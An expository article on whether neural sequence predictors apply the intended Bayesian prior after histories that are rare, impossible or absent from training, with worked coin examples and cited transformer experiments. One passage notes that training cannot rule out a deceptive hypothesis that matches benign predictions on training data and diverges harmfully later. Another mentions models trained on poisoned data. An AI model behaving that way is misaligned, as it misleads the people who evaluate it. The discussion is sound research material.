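# Whether neural networks follow the intended Bayesian prior on histories absent from training

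## Mixture prediction and what training leaves undetermined

A sequence predictor takes the beginning of a sequence and gives a probability to each symbol that could come next. Language models do this for text, where the symbols are fragments called tokens. Researchers also train much smaller neural networks on coin tosses, Markov chains and toy grammars, because they can calculate the best possible prediction for such data and compare the network's prediction with it. Bayes' rule gives the best prediction if one knows which sources could have produced the sequence and how common each of them is. Training pushes a network towards this Bayesian prediction, but only on beginnings that the training data make likely. Researchers disagree about what the network predicts after other beginnings.

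### Two coins and their mixture

Suppose a designer has two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one that lands heads with probability 0.8. To make a training sequence, the designer picks one at random with equal probability, tosses it many times and records the results, but not which coin it was. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences generated this way. Each coin is a source, meaning a rule that gives every possible sequence a probability. The coins' prior weights are their probabilities of being picked, one half each. These weights form the intended prior because the designer wants the network to predict with them. The tosses seen so far are the history.

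A predictor that knows all this, except which coin is in play, should average the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by how likely each coin is to be the one in play. Before the first toss the weights are equal and the prediction for heads is 0.5. If the first toss is heads, which the 0.8 coin was four times as likely to produce, the weights move to 0.8 and 0.2 and the prediction to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two more heads bring the odds in favor of the 0.8 coin to 64 to 1 and the prediction to 0.79. Each head multiplies these odds by four and each tail divides them by four, so the prediction depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

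In general, let w(s) be the prior weight of source s and P(h|s) the probability that s gives to a history h. The mixture gives the history the probability

m(h) = Σₛ w(s) P(h|s)

and its prediction for the next token x is a ratio of two such probabilities, with hx standing for the history followed by x:

m(x|h) = m(hx) / m(h) = Σₛ w(s|h) P(x|h,s), where w(s|h) = w(s) P(h|s) / m(h).

The updated weights w(s|h) are the posterior weights, and m(x|h) is the mixture predictor. The histories with m(h) above zero form the support of the mixture.

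A network can do this kind of updating while its weights stay fixed, because the history is part of its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, since the network learns the task from its context. In the experiments in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024), the context is a small data set of inputs and outputs that share a hidden rule, followed by an input whose output the network has to predict. Working out from a few tosses which coin is in play is about the simplest case of in-context learning.

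### Why training leads to the mixture predictor

Bayes' rule enters these networks through the usual training objective, the log loss, rather than through explicit programming. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). A network that gives heads a probability of 0.8 loses 0.22 nats if the coin lands heads and 1.61 nats if it lands tails.

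Mixtures do well on this measure. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows that the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any single source in it by at most log(1/w), where w is that source's prior weight. This bound is log 2, or 0.69 nats, for the two coins and 13.8 nats for a source with a prior weight of one in a million, however long the sequence.

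To see why a network should end up at the mixture predictor, start from how often things happen in the training data. A history h turns up with probability m(h). Among the sequences that begin with h, the share that goes on with x is m(x|h): of all sequences that open with a head, 80% come from the 0.8 coin, and so 68% have a second head. The posterior weights are therefore frequencies in the data, whatever else they may be. If q(x|h) is the network's prediction, its expected loss at this point in the sequence is

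L(q) = Σₕ m(h) Σₓ m(x|h) · [−log q(x|h)].

Now add and subtract log m(x|h) inside the brackets:

−log q(x|h) = −log m(x|h) + log [m(x|h) / q(x|h)].

Putting this back splits the loss in two:

L(q) = Σₕ m(h) Σₓ m(x|h) · [−log m(x|h)] + Σₕ m(h) · KL( m(·|h) ‖ q(·|h) ).

The first sum is the mixture predictor's own loss. It does not contain q, so training cannot lower it. In the second sum, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the two distributions agree. So the network reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when it matches the mixture predictor on every history in the support.

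The result was already known. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) derives the Bayesian mixture as the minimiser of expected log loss, and *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) proves the corresponding statement for prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on artificial data sets drawn from a chosen prior. Müller and colleagues say that a network needs unlimited data, the capacity to represent the mixture predictor, and a training procedure that finds it to match that predictor exactly. In experiments with coins, the results come close to the theory. Feder and Urbanke compared their two-coin transformer with one trained on coins of every possible bias, testing both on the same tosses of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. The two-coin transformer's total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the two exact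 mixture predictors.

Each term in the second sum has a factor m(h), so for a history with m(h) = 0 the term is zero whatever the network predicts. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, also conclude from this equation that minimising the expected loss places no restriction on predictions after prompts of probability zero.

### Histories too rare to affect the loss

Small positive values of m(h) are hardly better in practice. Suppose a network errs by 10 nats on one history, roughly the error from giving a 1 in 22,000 chance to a token to which the mixture predictor assigns probability 1. If the history has a probability of one in a billion, the error adds 0.00000001 nats to the average loss, which is too little to notice in any test score. Training is also unlikely to correct the error, because the chance that a million training sequences include the history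 even once is about 0.1%.

Tong and colleagues show that if a network's expected loss exceeds the mixture predictor's by Δ nats, then on a history of probability p each of its predicted probabilities differs from the mixture predictor's by at most √(Δ/2p). Feder and Urbanke's largest networks came within 0.01 bits per token of the mixture predictor, or about 0.007 nats, a very good fit. But with that Δ, the bound exceeds 1 for any single history rarer than about 1 in 290, so it doesn't limit the error there. The network may still predict correctly on such a history, and often does, but its average loss is no evidence that it will.

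Near-perfect loss can leave even in-context learning undetermined. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, start from a mixture of hidden Markov models (sources whose unseen internal state changes from step to step) for which the exact predictor provably learns from examples in its context. They then alter that predictor on a few long prompts, changing the top two probabilities so that a wrong answer becomes the most likely. Long prompts of this form are so improbable that, as they grow longer, the altered predictor's KL divergence from the original falls below any positive threshold. This is an existence proof, and nobody claims that ordinary training would produce such a predictor, but it shows that any argument from near-perfect loss to in-context learning needs a further premise.

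Everything so far concerns expected loss, which averages over all the sequences the mixture could produce, but an actual training run uses a finite sample. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that the loss on a finite sample is lowest when the network reproduces the sample's frequencies, if it can. A network that did this exactly would have memorised its training set, and the sample frequencies are undefined (0/0) after any history the set does not contain. The training loss therefore does not determine the network's predictions after absent histories, just as the expected loss does not determine them after impossible ones. If a network predicts well after absent histories, something other than its fit to the data must explain it.

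### Three kinds of unfamiliar history

"Absent from training" covers three situations, and Bayes' rule gives a different sort of result in each.

A zero-probability history is one that no source in the mixture could have produced. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. No such string begins with abaa, so the mixture gives that beginning probability zero. The formula for the prediction then becomes 0/0, and there is no correct Bayesian continuation, but the network still outputs a continuation. On impossible beginnings of eight letters, it kept the numbers of a's and b's equal 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Two further models, trained with an extra loss term on helpful or poisoned data, reached the same minimal test loss but kept the numbers equal at very different rates, so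 the test loss does not determine this rate.

An unsampled history has positive probability but is too rare to have occurred in training. For the two coins, one example is a run of 100 tosses with exactly 50 heads. Each coin produces such a run with a probability of about 16 in a trillion, so a million training sequences will almost certainly not include one. Bayes' rule still gives a definite prediction of 0.5, because equal numbers of heads and tails return the weights to one half each.

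Most unsampled histories are less unusual than the 50-heads case, where the number of heads is itself new to the network. Their exact order of heads and tails over 100 tosses is too improbable to expect in the training set, but the network will have seen many histories with the same number of heads, and the prediction depends only on that number. A network that has learned to count heads will therefore have seen the relevant count in training.

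The third kind concerns where the history comes from. An out-of-family source is one that the mixture does not contain, such as a fair coin among biased ones. A fair coin gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses about 8% of the time, so it regularly produces histories to which the mixture assigns almost no probability. Bayes' rule still gives a prediction wherever the history has positive probability, but that prediction may be poor. Müller and colleagues work this out for a mixture of two coins, with heads probabilities 0.3 and 0.6, used to predict a fair coin. After a few tosses, the average prediction is close to the true 0.5. As tosses accumulate, the weight of the 0.6 coin grows exponentially relative to that of the 0.3 coin, because 0.6 is closer to 0.5. The prediction therefore moves towards 0.6, and the mixture predictor becomes less accurate as it becomes more confident. A network that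 did the same would be following its intended prior, so a bad prediction on an out-of-family source does not show that a network has abandoned the prior.

In practice, whether a history is impossible or merely rare often depends on noise. Suppose one letter in a hundred in the a-and-b strings comes out wrong. Then abaa has positive probability. It could be aaaa with one error or aaab with two, and if those two beginnings are equally common, the single error is about 100 times as likely. Bayes' rule therefore treats the stray b as a misprint in a run of a's, and predicts a later run of b's long enough to match all the original a's, including the misprinted one. A network that kept the visible letters equal in number would be wrong under this prior. The correct continuation depends on the noise, since without it abaa has probability zero and no continuation is correct.

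Human-written text contains many misprints and garbled passages, so nearly any string has some small chance of occurring in it. Reizinger and colleagues therefore consider vanishingly small probabilities the more realistic case for language models. Noise can also change what networks predict. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks, which differed only in their random seeds, to give the label 0 to the input 0 and the label 1 to the input 1. All of them learned to do this, but their predictions differed for inputs between 0 and 1. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the inputs, these predictions became far more consistent. Once the inputs are noisy, Bayes' rule gives an answer for the values in between. At an input of 0.6, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the label 1.

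Even when there is a definite answer, the network may not give it. In another experiment, with functions that step up or down once, Müller and colleagues gave a trained transformer less and less probable contexts, all inside the support. It followed the Bayesian prediction closely on probable contexts, but on improbable ones it did something like copying the output of the nearest example. They remark that a probability very close to zero is much the same for a network as a probability of exactly zero, because the training set typically contains neither kind of data.

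### The prior over sources and the bias over functions

A network's "prior" can mean two things, and much of the disagreement about unfamiliar histories depends on distinguishing them. The intended prior is the set of weights over sources that the designer chooses when generating the data. Each toss in a history updates these weights. The other prior is the network's inductive bias, which is whatever in the architecture, initial parameters and training procedure leads the network to learn one function from histories to predictions rather than another that fits the training data equally well. Reizinger and colleagues liken this bias to a prior distribution over models. The training set as a whole updates it, and the updating ends before the network reads a test history.

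A network can match the mixture predictor after almost every history and still differ from it widely after a rare one. Suppose a network weighs the two coins correctly for 99 tosses, then switches to predicting 0.8 if heads are in the lead and 0.2 otherwise. After nearly every history of 100 tosses, one coin is far more probable than the other and the two methods agree. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the network predicts 0.2 and the mixture predictor 0.5. Averaged over all histories of 100 tosses, the difference adds less than a hundred-billionth of a nat to the expected loss on the next prediction. The intended prior is one half for each coin whichever method the network learned, so inspecting the prior would not reveal which one training had produced. Training could likewise fail to rule out a deceptive hypothesis, one that predicts as the benign hypothesis does on every training history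 but departs from it harmfully on some later one.

Feder and Urbanke express the distinction as two losses. The first arises across training sequences as the network learns the mixture predictor, and it depends on how complex that predictor is for the given architecture. The second arises within a single sequence as the mixture predictor identifies the source, and it depends on the prior over sources. If the architecture suits the task poorly, training may be unable to eliminate the first loss, even on common histories. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer without positional information, which therefore cannot count identical inputs, on coins of many different biases. When they showed it only heads, its predicted probability of heads stayed the same however many there were, while the correct probability kept rising.

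There are three views of what a network does on other histories when training has succeeded on the common ones. The first is that the network has learned the updating procedure itself and applies the intended prior even to histories absent from training. The second is that architecture and training determine its predictions on those histories, so they agree with the intended prior only because of a suitable inductive bias or luck. The third is that the network mixes the predictions of several Bayesian predictors with different priors, in proportions that depend on its training and on the history.

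## The view that the network keeps applying the intended prior

If the network has learned the updating procedure itself, anyone who has the training mixture can calculate what it will predict on new kinds of data, including where it will go wrong. Its mistakes are more useful evidence than its successes, because many good predictors would share the successes. Feder and Urbanke made these calculations for data sources outside the training mixture, and their transformers made very nearly the mistakes they had calculated.

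### Pairs under the wrong labels

In Feder and Urbanke's product sources, each token stands for a pair (u, v), and u and v each take one of eight values. A fixed table gives each of the 64 pairs a token label. The two coordinates follow independent Markov chains, so the next u depends only on the current u, and the next v only on the current v:

P(u′,v′|u,v) = T₁(u′|u) · T₂(v′|v).

Every training sequence has new transition matrices T₁ and T₂, while the table stays the same. To generate a matrix, Feder and Urbanke pick a depth between 1 and 8 at random. Each row is then the entry-by-entry product of that many random probability vectors, rescaled to sum to one. At depth 1 all possible rows are equally likely, and at greater depths most of the probability falls on a few next values. A predictor that uses the independence has 112 free parameters to learn within a sequence, compared with 4,032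 for a general 64 × 64 matrix.

The exact mixture predictor, called "informed Bayes", has the table and the rule for generating matrices, but not the matrices used to generate the current sequence. A predictor's regret is its expected extra log loss compared with a predictor that has the true matrices. On ordinary sequences with both coordinates at depth 4, informed Bayes has a regret of 0.062 bits after 1,024 tokens, and a two-layer transformer has a regret of 0.066 bits.

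For the test, they applied a random permutation to the 64 labels and kept it fixed throughout the sequence. The transformer's weights stayed as they were, and nothing in the input signalled the change. A relabelled source is exactly as predictable as before to someone who has its true matrix. Read through the training table, however, its two coordinates now depend on each other, and the mixture contains only independent pairs. Informed Bayes therefore settles on the best independent pair and keeps a regret of

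R∞ = H(U′|U) + H(V′|V) − H(U′,V′|U,V),

where H is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next value given the current one. The first two terms are the loss of the best independent prediction, and the third is the loss that remains even with the true matrix. At depth 4 they come to 5.345 − 3.108 = 2.237 bits per token. Uniform guessing over 64 labels costs 6 bits, so informed Bayes stays not far from guessing however long the sequence gets. A predictor that treated the labels as one general chain would eventually learn the true rows, and its regret would fall to zero.

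The transformers made the same lasting mistake as informed Bayes. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes had a regret of 2.299 bits on the test sequences, the two-layer transformer 2.309, and two four-layer transformers 2.300 and 2.305. At depth 1, where the calculated limit is 0.966 bits, the values were 1.039 for informed Bayes and 1.040 for the two-layer transformer. Feder and Urbanke also measured the KL divergence between the predictions themselves, which can differ even when the losses are equal. For the two-layer transformer, it averaged less than 0.005 bits at this point in the sequence.

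Agreement is worse earlier in the sequence, and more layers help. After 32 tokens at depth 4, the two-layer transformer's regret was 0.209 bits above that of informed Bayes, while both four-layer transformers were only 0.062 bits above it. All three had trained on the same number of sequences. The larger networks came closer to the mixture predictor both on ordinary sequences and on sequences from outside the mixture, as one would expect if they applied the same learned procedure to both.

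The 2.237 figure is a limited test of the prior, though, because R∞ is the same for any prior that leaves all pairs of chains possible. After enough tokens, the data outweigh the prior weights. The late agreement therefore shows that the network kept treating the coordinates as independent, but it is little evidence that the network kept the intended weights. The weights matter most early in a sequence, where the four-layer transformers' largest gaps were 0.129 and 0.137 bits on relabelled sequences, compared with 0.044 and 0.049 bits on ordinary ones.

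### A source that changes midway

In a second test, the sequence begins as an ordinary product source, and after 256 tokens one or both matrices change to newly drawn ones. Informed Bayes adapts slowly because its mixture contains only sources that stay constant, so it keeps pooling the old tokens with the new. Both the true probabilities and the predictions of informed Bayes are products over the two coordinates. The KL divergence is therefore a sum over the coordinates, and it should be exactly twice as large when both matrices change as when one does.

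After 1,024 tokens at depth 4, one new matrix added 0.173 bits to the two-layer transformer's regret. Doubling the unrounded figure predicts 0.345 bits for two new matrices, and Feder and Urbanke measured 0.350. They point out that any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and in the same way would show this doubling. A better test of the prior is to compare the network's increase with that of informed Bayes itself, which was about 0.355 bits.

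The transformer's slow recovery after a change also fits this view. With two new matrices, its regret was still 0.416 bits 768 tokens after the change, compared with 0.417 for informed Bayes. On an ordinary depth-4 sequence, the transformer reaches a regret of 0.1 bits after about 725 tokens. Ignoring the first 256 tokens would have given it much lower regret after the change, but a predictor for constant sources uses the whole history.

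Two further tests use sources from the training mixture. In one, the rows of the transition matrix all derive from a single hidden set of token frequencies, so a predictor can estimate what follows a token that has just appeared for the first time. When this happened after 64 tokens from a depth-1 source, informed Bayes saved 0.799 bits over uniform guessing and an eight-layer transformer saved 0.793. A transformer trained on sources without shared frequencies guessed almost uniformly, as it should. The other test measures how much a predictor gains from the order of the tokens, beyond their frequencies. For the transformer, Feder and Urbanke calculated this gain by comparison with a twin trained on shuffled sequences. After 64 tokens from a depth-3 source, the gain was 0.262 bits for informed Bayes and 0.263 for the transformer.

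### Averages that match no single source

In 2024, Müller and colleagues tested whether a network's generalisation can be predicted from its training mixture. Each context held up to 100 examples of an unknown function, with a little Gaussian noise on each output. The training functions came from a finite list, which allowed them to compute the exact posterior. At test time, they used examples from functions that were not on the list.

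One transformer was trained only on step functions, which jump once from one height to another. Given examples from a sloping straight line, it predicted a smooth curve. Many steps fit such examples about equally well, and the exact Bayesian prediction is their average. At an input x, this average includes the jump of every candidate whose step lies to the left of x, so it rises gradually as x moves right and passes more of the steps.

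Another transformer was trained on sine curves that all had the same frequency but different horizontal offsets. When given examples from a sine with a lower frequency, it predicted a nearly flat line. No offset fits such examples clearly, so the posterior spreads over many offsets, and when the curves are averaged, the peaks of some cancel the troughs of others.

A third transformer trained on a mixture of straight lines and level sine curves, and it learned to fit a sine on a slight slope, which is neither. Müller and colleagues report that Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni had argued in 2023 that transformers could not generalise in this way. The posterior average explains how they can. If lines have a total weight of p and sines 1 − p, the prediction is

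p · (ax + b) + (1 − p) · (c + 0.2 sin(3πx + δ)),

taking one line and one sine for simplicity. This curve has a slope of pa and a wave of height 0.2(1 − p), although no source in the mixture has both. Longer training brought the transformer's curve closer to the exact one, with diminishing returns.

Averaging of this kind can miss the best combination of sources. Müller and colleagues also trained on steps that could go up or down, and tested on a function that goes up and later comes down. An equal mix of one upward and one downward step could reproduce it exactly. The posterior does not produce this mix, because it weights each source by how well that source alone fits all the examples, and each of these two fits some of them very badly. The exact Bayesian prediction is much too flat, and so was the transformer's.

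The sloped sine should also disappear as examples accumulate, because the odds between the best line and the best sine grow exponentially unless the two fit equally well, and the exact posterior soon puts almost all its weight on one of them. However, the transformer kept predicting a sloped sine when given more examples, even though their number was within the range used in training. Its prediction had the right shape but no longer followed the prior. These comparisons also rely on plots of mean predictions, so they are a looser test than the divergences Feder and Urbanke measured.

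### When following the prior means predicting badly

The coin example from the previous section, with a prior on biases 0.3 and 0.6 and a coin that is actually fair, shows how fast a posterior can settle on a wrong source. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.693 nats to the log odds in favour of the 0.6 coin, and each tail adds ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.560. With a fair coin the average is

½ · 0.693 − ½ · 0.560 ≈ 0.067 nats per toss.

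After 100 tosses the expected log odds are 6.7 nats, or roughly 800 to 1, in favour of the 0.6 coin. If heads and tails stay balanced throughout, the prediction starts at 0.45, passes the correct value of 0.5 after about ten tosses and reaches almost 0.6 by the hundredth. By chance, about 14% of sequences still favour the 0.3 coin after 100 tosses, but fewer than one in a thousand do after 1,000.

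The drift of 0.067 nats is the difference between two KL divergences. A fair coin diverges from the 0.3 coin by 0.087 nats per toss and from the 0.6 coin by 0.020, so the posterior concentrates on the 0.6 coin and the mixture predictor keeps losing 0.020 nats per toss. The regret that remained after relabelling has the same cause. So if a network predicts an out-of-family source better than the mixture predictor does, that counts against the first view.

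Müller and colleagues worked out their coin example on paper, but Feder and Urbanke ran a similar test on the transformer they had trained on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. They gave it tosses of a coin with bias 0.4. Informed Bayes converges on the 0.2 coin, and after 256 tosses its regret was 0.151 bits, compared with 0.130 bits for the transformer. The transformer therefore did better than it would have by following the prior. When the bias instead switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the transformer's regret was at one point 0.174 bits below that of informed Bayes.

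A second transformer of the same size, trained on coins of every bias, stayed within 0.009 bits of its own mixture predictor on the same sequences. The two networks probably behaved differently because their training data differed. When biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every number of heads in 256 tosses is equally likely. A coin with bias 0.4 gives about 102 heads. The chance that the 0.2 and 0.8 coins produce between 102 and 154 heads is about 3 in 10 trillion, and training used 1.28 million sequences. The first transformer almost certainly never trained on such a count at the end of a sequence, so training had not fixed its response to one.

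### What the theory guarantees

Experiments can only sample the possible shifts between training and test data. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a bound that covers many shifts at once. Their setting is regression, where a task is an unknown function with noisy outputs, a context holds n examples, and training minimises squared error. The Bayesian answer is then the posterior mean of the output. Let π be the distribution of training tasks and μ the distribution of test tasks, and let ε be the network's average squared distance from the posterior mean on training tasks. The network's average squared error on test tasks, measured from the true function, is at most

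4R √[(χ²(μ,π) + 1) · ε] + 2B.

Here R is a bound on the size of the functions' values, and B is the posterior mean's average squared error on the test tasks. χ² + 1 measures the shift as the average, over training tasks, of the squared ratio of a task's test probability to its training probability. If the test uses only tasks that make up a thousandth of training, in their original proportions, the ratio is 1,000 for those tasks and zero for the rest, so χ² + 1 is 1,000. With R = 1 and ε = 0.000001, the first term is then about 0.13.

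The first term comes from rewriting the average over test tasks as an average over training tasks, with each task weighted by the ratio of its test probability to its training probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates this ratio from the network's squared distance from the posterior mean, which is at most 4R². The term depends on the network only through ε, so a closer match to the posterior mean on training tasks reduces it for every shift with a finite χ², although larger shifts need a smaller ε to keep the term equally small.

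Ma and colleagues then show that a large enough transformer trained on enough tasks can make ε arbitrarily small. This step assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest training loss in the whole class, which nobody can guarantee for gradient descent. They say that the transformer's size and the number of tasks should grow with the shift, but not how large the transformer must be. Under these assumptions, for functions of d inputs with smoothness β, the error falls at the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) as the number of examples n grows, even though the network does not receive β. If each task's probability at test time is at most a fixed multiple of its probability in training, no predictor, even one designed for μ, has a faster rate.

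They also tested a 24-layer transformer on 100,000 random functions that depend on their five inputs only through a single weighted sum. With 30 examples in the context, its error under a shifted distribution stayed close to its error without the shift, and in both cases its error was lower for smoother functions.

The theorem supports the first view for familiar sources in new proportions. If the test includes tasks that have zero probability in training, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Ma and colleagues list this kind of shift among the cases where further training may help. Relabelled product sources, sloped sines and a fair coin among biased ones are all such tasks, so the theorem does not explain the most striking experimental results. One could apply the same inequality to histories instead of sources, since a source outside the mixture may still produce only histories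 that the mixture allows. In that case χ² is finite but grows exponentially with the length of the history. For 256 tosses of the 0.4 coin under the two-coin mixture, χ² + 1 exceeds 10¹⁹.

### How unfamiliar the test histories were

Every test history in these experiments had positive probability under the training mixture. In the product sources, all entries of the transition matrices are positive, so any sequence of labels can occur, including those produced by permuting the labels or changing the matrices midway. Coins with biases strictly between 0 and 1 can produce any sequence of tosses. In Müller and colleagues' regression tasks, Gaussian noise gives every set of outputs a positive probability density. Bayes' rule therefore gave a definite answer in each case, which the researchers could compare with the network's.

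A history with positive probability can still be very rare, and the tests differ in how rare their histories are. Interpreted with the training table, a relabelled depth-1 source looks like two independent chains with a combined uncertainty of 5.92 bits per token. Genuine depth-1 sources, the least predictable in training, average 4.95 bits, and Feder and Urbanke's standard error implies a spread of only about 0.13 bits between sources. Training almost certainly included no source this random, yet after 1,024 tokens the two-layer transformer's regret was within 0.001 bits of that of informed Bayes. This is extrapolation, but of an easy kind, because by then each row of a coordinate's matrix has had about 128 observations, so a predictor that just used the observed frequencies would come close to the Bayesian answer.

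An older regression experiment gives a harder case. Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, trained transformers on outputs that were noisy weighted sums of 20 inputs, with the weights taken from a short list of possible vectors. Of the six procedures they compared with the transformers, the exact posterior mean was always the closest. It weights each vector w on the list in proportion to

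exp[ −Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2σ² ],

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the examples and σ is the noise level. When Pathak and colleagues rescaled or shifted the vectors at test time, the transformers and the posterior mean behaved similarly. When they rescaled the inputs instead, the transformers suffered more.

The formula suggests why. It contains no term for the probability of the inputs, because every source generates them in the same way and that probability cancels. The exact predictor therefore handles an input three times the usual length like any other. But the squared length of such an input is about 180, while training inputs average 20 with a standard deviation of about 6, so a network has not been trained on inputs like it. An unfamiliar feature can therefore disturb a network's prediction even when it is irrelevant under Bayes' rule.

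Feder and Urbanke suggest a way transformers could imitate informed Bayes that would explain both the successes and the failures. Attention layers would collect the relevant counts from the history, and the other layers would learn a map from counts to predictions. The network could then handle a history in a new order as long as its counts were familiar. On unfamiliar counts, its predictions would depend on how the learned map extrapolates. Feder and Urbanke present this as a hypothesis and have not checked it inside the networks. They also say that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. Their networks were small, with at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols.

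If the hypothesis is right, the network applies the intended prior to any history that reduces to statistics covered in training. Whether it does so for other histories depends on the network. Even for the covered statistics, this assumes that training draws on the full range of sources, because a network trained on only a few regression tasks may learn a prior over those tasks instead.

The tests also average over randomly generated histories, with 1,024 at each depth in the relabelling experiment. Like the training loss, they therefore give no evidence about histories too rare to be sampled. None of the experiments used a zero-probability history, for which the intended prior gives no prediction to compare with the network's.

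## The view that architecture and training decide the answer

Log loss does not constrain predictions after zero-probability histories, so those predictions can only come from the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure. On the second view, these factors also determine many predictions after histories that are possible but too rare to occur in training.

Even a smooth predictor can change at one input and stay the same at all the inputs that matter for the loss. Tong and colleagues show this with a polynomial. A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before it computes anything else. Let a₁, …, aₘ be the embeddings of the instructions that appear in training, and b the embedding of an instruction that does not. The function

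q(E) = Πⱼ ‖E − aⱼ‖² / ‖b − aⱼ‖²

is 0 at every aⱼ and 1 at b. Adding a large multiple of q to one of the predictor's outputs changes the prediction at b as much as one likes and leaves the predictions at all the training instructions alone.

The rival functions can also be ordinary. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin x with its degree-nine Taylor polynomial. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. A network trained only on data from the inner interval still has to produce values outside it, and the data hardly favour either curve.

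### How examples can outweigh an unfamiliar instruction

Tong and colleagues ask whether in-context learning can still work when a prompt contains an instruction that training never paired with the intended task. One of their examples is *revert*, which speakers of Indian English may use for "reply" and which in programming usually means "undo". In their model, a prompt consists of an instruction i, N worked examples and a query. If t* is the intended task and t a competing one, Bayes' rule gives the log odds in favour of t as

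r(i) + λ + Σₙ log [P(xₙ,yₙ|t) / P(xₙ,yₙ|t*)], with r(i) = log [P(i|t) / P(i|t*)].

Here λ collects the prior weights and the query. The sum falls steadily as examples accumulate, because examples of t* are on average more probable under t* than under t. But if training used the instruction for t and never for t*, r(i) is infinite, and no number of examples can offset it. If training used the instruction for neither task, r(i) is the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined.

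To obtain a finite value, Tong and colleagues start from a familiar instruction i₀ and move in a straight line from its embedding to that of the unfamiliar instruction j:

E(s) = (1 − s)·E(i₀) + s·E(j), with s running from 0 to 1.

No words correspond to the points in between, but a transformer can process any list of numbers. A scoring function made of transformer components therefore gives r a value at every point of the line, and Tong and colleagues require these values to match the Bayesian ones at familiar instructions. If all the components are smooth enough to have convergent Taylor series, a finite chain of Taylor expansions covers the line. Adding up the most that r can change within each link gives a finite bound on the total change. (The argument excludes the common activation function ReLU, which has a kink.)

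The result is a Bayesian predictor extended to the unfamiliar instruction. For large N, the network's error in the probability of an answer is then at most

β·e^(−αN) + ε.

The rate α depends on how well the examples distinguish the intended task from the closest competing task. β includes the penalty for the instruction, and ε accounts for the difference between the network and the extended predictor.

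Suppose an unfamiliar instruction favours the wrong task by 10 nats and each example favours the right one by 2. Five examples cancel the instruction, and after ten the odds are about 22,000 to 1 for the right task. Repeating the same instruction before every example adds no further penalty, provided the repetitions count as copies of a single choice. But if every example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction, each instruction can add its own penalty. If each penalty is 10 nats, the wrong task gains a net 8 nats with every example. If only one example in ten has such an instruction, the penalty averages 1 nat per example, and the right task still gains, but by an average of 1 nat per example instead of 2.

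The exponential term does not depend on the details of the continuation. As Tong and colleagues point out, any finite value of r would give the same rate. Making r finite may well be useful, but it departs from the intended prior. Under exact Bayesian updating, a word that training used only for "undo" permanently rules out "reply", provided the examples have some chance of occurring under "undo", which the theorem assumes. A network that recovers from such a word has replaced a zero in the intended prior with a small positive number.

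The theorem also assumes a finite list of tasks that can be distinguished by their examples, and it does not show that ε is small. Tong and colleagues bound ε by the network's error at the familiar instruction, plus the distance to the unfamiliar one multiplied by how fast the two predictors can change along the way. A low training loss can help keep the first term small, but the second depends on how the network behaves between and beyond the training instructions.

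### How closely transformers follow the extended predictor

Tong and colleagues measured this gap in five small transformers with three modular arithmetic tasks, for which they could calculate the extended predictor. They expressed distance as a multiple of the typical distance between two training instructions. The table gives the largest difference in the probability of any answer along the line, averaged over the five networks.

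| Distance from the familiar instruction | Gap with 1 example | Gap with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.543 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.562 |

When a new instruction differs from a familiar one as much as the familiar ones differ from each other (a distance of 1), the network is already far from the extended predictor, and 64 examples do not bring it closer. Tong and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, where the gap stays moderate, but the lower rows seem more relevant because a new word is unlikely to lie within a quarter of the usual distance from an old one.

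The network's own error can also dominate even when no instruction is unfamiliar. In a related experiment, every example clearly separated addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17. After eight examples, the exact posterior put less than a trillionth of its weight on the wrong tasks, while five trained transformers had an average error of 6.3%. After 64 examples, their average error was still 0.28%. The transformers learned from the examples, but their error fell much more slowly than the exponential term.

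A network has to learn from its training data whether repeated instructions count once. To test this, Tong and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which up to 64 instruction slots held copies of a smaller number of independently drawn instructions. The networks' preference for the suggested task rose with the number of distinct instructions and showed no clear dependence on the number of copies, as it should. But the effect was much too small. Under the exact rule, replacing an instruction that favours addition with one that favours subtraction moves the log odds by 2.62 nats, and each further distinct instruction adds the same amount. In the fitted results, going from 1 to 64 distinct instructions added about 0.02 nats in total, so these networks were far from the posterior even though the direction of the effect agreed with the theory.

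Qwen3-235B, a language model, also responds differently to fixed and varying instructions. Its confidence in a sum settles when the examples consistently use the wrong arithmetic symbol but stays erratic when the symbols vary.

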